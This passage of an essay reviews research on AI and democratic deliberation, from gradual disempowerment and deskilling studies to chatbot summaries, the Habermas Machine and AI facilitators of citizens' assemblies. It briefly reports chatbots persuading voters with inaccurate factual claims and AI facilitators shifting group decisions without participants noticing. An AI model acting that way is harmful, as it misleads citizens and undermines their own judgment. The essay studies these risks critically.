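His starting assumption fits some decisions better than others. Two engineers can agree on which bid buys a sound bridge for less money. Whether a health service should spend more on a dying patient has no answer of that kind, as NICE accepted when it set up its Citizens Council. The premise about understanding is also too broad. Most voters couldn't follow the Bank of England's forecasting models, but they can rely on outside economists to object when something looks wrong. An algorithm threatens legitimacy in a new way only if outside experts can't follow it either, or can't get access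 to it.

Danaher's doubts about human review look justified. Scottish officials read all 2,000 responses to check Consult, but a government that did this every time would save no work. Reviewers will read samples instead, and in time some will never have analysed a full set of responses themselves.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, starts from a different assumption, that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, those institutions have less reason to serve people, and votes may not make up for the lost bargaining power. People can lose influence this way without any single step that looks like a seizure of power, and losses in one area can speed up losses in another, as when companies that no longer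 need workers lobby for laws that suit them.

Oil states provide a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxpayers but still need people to staff the police and the ministries. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. The premise is therefore plausible but disputed. Evidence about expert bodies can't settle the dispute, because having an independent central bank doesn't make a country depend less on its workers.

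Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with citizens' influence, which people can lose while still reasoning well. In *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, Giovanola (2026) suggests that people who let AI form their political beliefs may lose shared civic skills, which would contribute to disempowerment. In Mill's argument, the loss of influence comes first, and citizens have less reason to think about public affairs once institutions stop responding to them.

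Kai Yao, an informatics researcher at the University of Edinburgh, makes a third argument in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026). Yao asks what people would still need to learn if AI carried out every assigned task without error, and names five capacities: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising a system, and taking part in shared practices. Yao uses the term "capacity dissolution" for cases where the output stays good but people can no longer explain, challenge or repair what produced it.

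Yao distinguishes capacity dissolution from ordinary deskilling. A doctor who no longer calculates risk scores by hand has lost little, as long as they can still tell when a score makes no sense. Capacity dissolution can happen even while specialists keep their skills and people have a formal right of appeal. It also builds up, because each successful delegation can remove a chance to learn to supervise the next one. Yao recommends some "formative friction", such as requiring users to state a goal or face a counterargument before they accept a result.

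The paper is a conceptual argument and presents no measurements. Its premise that capacities need regular use has some support from research on citizens' assemblies. Members of Austria's Good Council lost about half of their knowledge advantage within eight months. The premise that good output can hide a loss of capacity is also plausible, and a school experiment supports it.

A more serious weakness is that Yao's five capacities mix what people can do with what institutions let them do. An asylum claimant who can't challenge a summary because the Home Office won't show it to them may still be able to spot its mistakes. A minister could quickly fix this by ordering officials to send out the summaries, but that wouldn't help claimants who had lost the ability to understand them. A government couldn't tell which problem it had from a study that scored both as lost capacity.

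### Taking the tool away

The removal test, which checks whether people can still do a task once the tool is gone, has been easier to run in schools than in politics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand pupils, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, others used a version designed to give hints written with teachers' help and not to reveal answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without any help.

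During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse, and those who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done better.

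These pupils failed to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had. This may be the more relevant result for delegation, since much of any loss may fall on the next generation. Two tools built on the same model had different effects, so design also matters.

Evidence on the loss of an existing skill comes from a study of Polish doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths in the bowel but still carried out some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The margin of error on this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

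Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real drop this fast would be alarming. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also became much busier. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Nobody tested whether the doctors recovered after a few weeks without the tool, which would show whether they had lost the skill or were only out of practice.

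AI tutors had mixed effects on learning in trials published in 2026. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning platform with an AI tutor. Gains were small, similar to those from the platform without AI, and pupils rarely opened the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with sections of the same course that had no access.

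The setting may explain why the two school trials had different results. Teachers in Sierra Leone guided the sessions, while pupils in Tennessee could choose whether to use the tutor and mostly ignored it. Google was also testing its own product. Neither point explains why grades fell at the university. Students there may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but lower grades alone aren't enough to establish this. Citizens who consult a chatbot about politics have no teacher to guide them and no exam to prepare for, so their situation is closer to that of the pupils in Tennessee than those in Sierra Leone.

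These experiments tested skills very different from civic judgment. An equation has a right answer and a laboratory can check whether a growth was dangerous, but nobody can mark a citizen's view on how many jobs are worth losing to bring down inflation. Doctors who examine patients every week also have a practised skill to lose, whereas most voters have never weighed an interest rate decision in any detail. The experiments make it plausible that people can perform better with AI while becoming less able to do without it, but they provide no estimate of how large such an effect would be in politics.

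### Chatbots and political questions

AI could help citizens most by answering their questions. A central bank publishes the same minutes for everybody, and its officials are only available during office hours. A chatbot can explain those minutes at any hour, in different languages, to someone who doesn't know what a bond is, and can repeat the explanation as needed. The one-page statement from Oregon's citizen panels taught readers something about a ballot measure, but readers couldn't ask follow-up questions, such as what the measure would mean for their own rent.

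A chatbot can help people understand a public decision only if the government publishes its reasons. It can help a resident read a 300-page planning report, but it can't help an asylum claimant find out what is in a summary that hasn't been released. It can also produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with why officials acted. As good chatbots spread, more people could use the government's evidence, which is a reason to publish more of it.

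Early results on knowledge are encouraging. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) asked British participants to research political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Political knowledge rose about as much in both groups. The researchers also estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. Matching a search engine is a modest success, but it counts against the fear that chatbots mostly mislead people. The researchers measured what people believed after looking things up and did not test whether they could judge an argument.

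Some effects of talking with an AI outlast the conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a model that used evidence to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later, with no further help. The study does not show whether they would reason better about the next rumour.

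Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. Giovanola cites a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots changed political opinions most when they filled their replies with factual claims. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A voter who feels well informed after such a conversation may have come to believe several false claims.

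Giovanola also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, citing Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose three Dutch experiments did not find it. Participants, including more than 1,300 civil servants in the last experiment, followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. People may still defer too much to both, but the result suggests that what we know about deference to human experts is a reasonable starting point for understanding deference to AI.

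No published study seems to have tested whether people reason worse about politics after relying on a chatbot and then losing it. Researchers could test this during a long local dispute, such as a fight over a new road. They would randomly assign residents to a chatbot that answers questions directly, a version that first asks for their view and then challenges it, as Yao's formative friction would require, or no chatbot. A few months later, everyone would judge a different dispute from a file of conflicting evidence, without AI. If the group given direct answers did worst, that would be the first real evidence that handing political questions to AI weakens people's ability to think about them.

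## AI systems used inside public deliberation

A 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received a summary in their own language, written by an AI tool called Dembrane and reviewed by a facilitator. The tool made no decisions, but it gave people without a shared language a common text to work on.

Organisers and researchers are also trying out AI that chairs discussions, drafts common statements or stands in for absent people. Chwalisz and colleagues, who compare deliberative capacity to a set of muscles, warn that such tools can speed up recommendations by removing the work that makes members better at deliberating. Citizens' deliberative capacity could then erode even in events meant to protect it.

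### Seven capacities and three kinds of automation

The table describes each of their seven capacities in plain words, with one use of AI that might build it and one that might replace it.

| Capacity | What a person does | AI could build it by | AI could replace it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Works out what they think and why | Asking them questions before the discussion | Guessing their view from demographic data |
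| Reasoning | Weighs evidence and competing claims | Turning a long information pack into a podcast | Weighing the claims for them |
| Dialogue | Listens, responds and gives reasons | Translating speech as people talk | Writing their contribution |
| Vulnerability | Shares feelings and sits through conflict | Pointing out an objection the group has passed over | Softening harsh words before anyone hears them |
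| Collaboration | Helps turn separate opinions into a joint judgment | Drafting a summary for members to revise | Presenting a finished list of the group's themes |
| Imagination | Pictures alternatives clearly enough to compare them | Finding earlier attempts at the same problem | Supplying the alternatives |
| Facilitation | Keeps a discussion fair and productive | Privately prompting a novice facilitator | Deciding who speaks and for how long |

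Chwalisz and colleagues also sort automation into three classes by how much practice it takes away. Automating transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling takes away almost none, because people don't learn to deliberate by doing these tasks. Automating a first summary or a shortlist of questions for an expert takes away some work that members could have learned from, but it may still be justified when time is short, provided members can question the result. Automating the discussion itself is self-defeating, because members get a document without having deliberated.

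Facilitation does not fit neatly into this scheme. Most assemblies already hire professionals to run their discussions, so replacing them with software takes little practice away from members. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that a human facilitator who does all the work also leaves a group no better at running itself. They leave open the hard case of a tool that produces a better recommendation, which members understand but could not have written.

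These classes are predictions. Chwalisz and colleagues say that they have to "reason deductively" about most tools, because few have faced a removal test.

### One summary, made in two ways

Suppose an assembly spends a morning at eight tables discussing whether to close the city centre to cars. A nurse explains that she drives home at 4 a.m., when no buses run.

In the version where AI replaces skill, a language model summarises the transcripts over lunch as five themes, shown on a screen under the heading "what you said". The nurse's point is lost under the theme "public transport". The list looks reasonable, so nobody objects, and members spend the afternoon voting on it. Practitioners told Chwalisz and colleagues that participants lose energy at this point. One, Zakia Elvang of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy, describes the danger as a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants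 and what they produced.

In the version that builds skill, members at each table first list the main points themselves. They then compare their list with the model's draft, correct the mistakes and add what is missing. Members at the nurse's table notice that the draft leaves out night workers, and have to decide whether those workers need an exemption, a night bus or just a mention. Pairs of tables then merge their lists. This might take an extra hour, but members practise judging what matters in a long argument, a skill they could use at a school meeting or when reading the news.

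Assembly members should write their own list of themes before reading an AI draft, because a draft can steer its readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary above mock search results moved towards the summary's position. Assembly members who have just had the discussion may be harder to sway than someone reading alone, but it is easier to correct a draft's wording than to notice that its five themes are the wrong ones.

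### The case for larger discussions

Forty people can summarise their own discussion, but 10,000 can't, because reading 100 words from each would take about 67 hours at 250 words a minute. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI can get around this limit by asking each participant questions that make them reflect, grouping and summarising thousands of contributions, and moderating many conversations at once. Each extra participant then requires some computing time and almost no staff time. They want AI to preserve people's control over their own choices, encourage respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and add to citizens' efforts without replacing them.

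*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a land-use dispute. Weinberg also hopes that AI can explain technical documents in plain language during a discussion and track what governments later do with the recommendations. Weinberg thinks that the tools are ready, but that public bodies lack the staff and rules to check them.

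Weinberg and Enríquez and colleagues all worry that summaries lose minority views. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan and a summary that folds the 200 about one immigrant neighbourhood into "community impact". Enríquez and colleagues cite Zhu and others, who found that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and that the order of the comments affects the result.

They propose that people check any text that AI writes, that tools offer several options instead of one, that participants can decline to use AI, and that designers add pauses that make people think. Weinberg wants participants to correct a summary before it reaches decision-makers. Independent testers would also check whether a tool preserves dissent about as well as human summarisers do, and governments would not use tools that fail. Weinberg also favours publicly governed, open-source platforms over private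 ones. Checking the AI's summary would give participants some of the practice in the skill-building summary above, although in a group of 10,000 most could check only how it treated their own comment.

Each person also has less reason to study in a larger discussion. By the earlier formula, an informed vote worth $100 to a member of a 100-person assembly is worth $1 in a group of 10,000, and studying at a cost of $60 is no longer worthwhile once a group has more than about 166 members. Organisers would have to rely on people's interest in the subject, or on their wish not to look foolish in a small discussion group.

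Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, object to making efficiency the aim. They want designers to slow people down, and tried this in 2024 with about 70 people at workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. Participants discussed how the European Union should help workers affected by AI, and could consult a chatbot only by agreeing on a single question for the facilitator to type. In several sessions, having to agree on a question led participants to discuss what they needed to know before they turned to solutions. The team designed the chatbot to reply with flat, official-sounding policy notes, and participants pointed out omissions and contradictions in them.

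Those are the habits an assembly should build. But the evidence consists of field notes and conversations with facilitators, collected by the project that designed the tool. Half of the Brussels group worked in policymaking and may already have spent years critically examining official documents. The workshops had no comparison group and didn't test participants' skills.

### The Habermas Machine and what followed

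The best-known attempt to automate the search for agreement is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used those predictions to run a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading statements and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

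Suppose two people want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it as it is, and one wants to try the change in local elections first. If the first four prefer the trial to their opponents' policy, the trial beats either policy by three votes to two, even though it is only one person's first choice. The trial therefore wins under a counting method that compares statements in pairs, like the one the researchers used. In an ordinary discussion, someone would have had to think of that compromise and persuade the others to accept it.

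*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 British residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended up less divided than they began. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, while the revised drafts gave minorities somewhat more weight.

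These results measure how much people liked the statements and how far their opinions moved. They don't show that anyone became better at finding common ground, because that was the machine's task. Participants practised giving reasons and criticising a text, but never spoke to one another. The researchers also ran a "virtual citizens' assembly" in which a representative sample met for three one-hour sessions and spent about 15 minutes on each question. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that the assembly heard no expert testimony.

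Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that using the Habermas Machine counts as deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have already written from AI that writes the agreement for them. By that distinction, the Habermas Machine risks replacing deliberation, while software that points out a sentence most participants already support does not. Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, say that people who never meet may miss out on the trust and empathy that can form in person.

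One proposal is to scale up AI-assisted deliberation in layers. A thousand residents would split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and an AI system would look for agreement at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all of them. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. The published results so far come from groups of five or fewer.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which removes people from the discussion altogether. It argues that even with a fast AI mediator, participants still have to do all the reading and writing, so their attention sets the limit. Using representatives would save a great deal of time, but it is close to a pure case of the self-defeating class, since reading and answering other people's arguments is most of the practice.

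Simulated participants may not predict what real ones would conclude. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI agents with a 2017 panel of South Koreans that considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Even agents built from real survey respondents' records failed to match the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions later changed. Letting the agents debate did not consistently bring them closer to the panel than having each one reason alone.

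### Software that runs the meeting

In other experiments, people do the talking and AI facilitates. In the clearest success, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5% of groups with AI facilitation picked the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups on their own. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator got people to share more information, but their groups were no more likely to choose the best option. Both studies scored the group's decision with the facilitator present, so neither shows how the same people would do without it.

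Public questions seldom have a correct answer, so a closer comparison is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which groups decided how to divide money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement or make participation more equal. They slightly reduced how much people said to one another and shifted money towards particular charities. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Groups can evidently like a facilitator without noticing that it has influenced their decision, so satisfaction surveys would miss this influence.

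Some complaints about AI facilitators concern how they interact with the group. Participants in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) found a facilitator that followed a fixed script pushy and bad at picking up on social cues. They responded better to a version that had learned to step in less often and leave the group room to talk. That version probably also gives people more practice at deliberating, though the researchers evaluated only the discussions, not what participants could do afterward.

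### Do people deliberate better afterwards?

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that comes closest to testing deliberative skill. The researchers gave 1,173 Americans a short briefing on one of three disputed policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Some participants then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without the chatbot.

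Li and colleagues scored each message on qualities such as the reasons it gave and its respect for counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that prepared with the chatbot scored above the typical group that had watched the video. Writing alone produced no clear improvement. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

People argued better after the AI was removed, which is encouraging, but this was a short test, done within minutes and on the topic they had just discussed with the AI. Li and colleagues also used the same model to coach participants and to score their messages, so participants may have scored higher for habits the model had encouraged. They report that its scores agreed well with a hand check of a sample of 108 messages and with scores from a second Google model. They didn't test what people knew about the policy, and after the discussion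 all three groups gave similar answers to most survey questions.

*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) compared three ways of teaching students to make decisions about climate change, scoring their skills before and after. Average scores rose from 12.3 to 18.3 with AI-assisted inquiry, from 12.7 to 17.3 with inquiry alone and from 12.3 to 14.9 with traditional lessons. Students gained 2.0 points more with inquiry alone than with traditional lessons, and AI added another 1.4. Most of the advantage over traditional lessons therefore came from having students investigate the problem, which a teacher can arrange without AI.

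No trial seems to have done the same with members of a real citizens' assembly. Assemblies also differ from classrooms because their organisers usually have a report to deliver, whereas a teacher wants students to learn.

### People who would rather not take part

AI may also change who takes part. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, and randomly varied whether a person or AI would do each task (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). When AI would do the task, people were less willing to take part, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected a worse discussion, by about 0.22 standard deviations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty".

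Respondents particularly disliked AI that summarised content, organised arguments or combined opinions, the uses that supporters of larger discussions value most. They minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI had little or no aversion to its use.

The penalty is modest, and it was found among people who had only read about the events. Participants in the charity experiment liked having an AI facilitator once they had used one. But residents are invited before they have tried one, so first impressions affect who volunteers. Suppose half of a city's residents distrust AI, and 3% of residents normally accept an invitation to an assembly. If mentioning AI cuts that to 2% among those who distrust it and changes nothing among the rest, their share of the volunteers falls from 50% to 40%. A lottery that balances age and education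 would not correct this, because the divide that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found does not follow age or education. To correct it, organisers would also have to ask volunteers what they think of AI.
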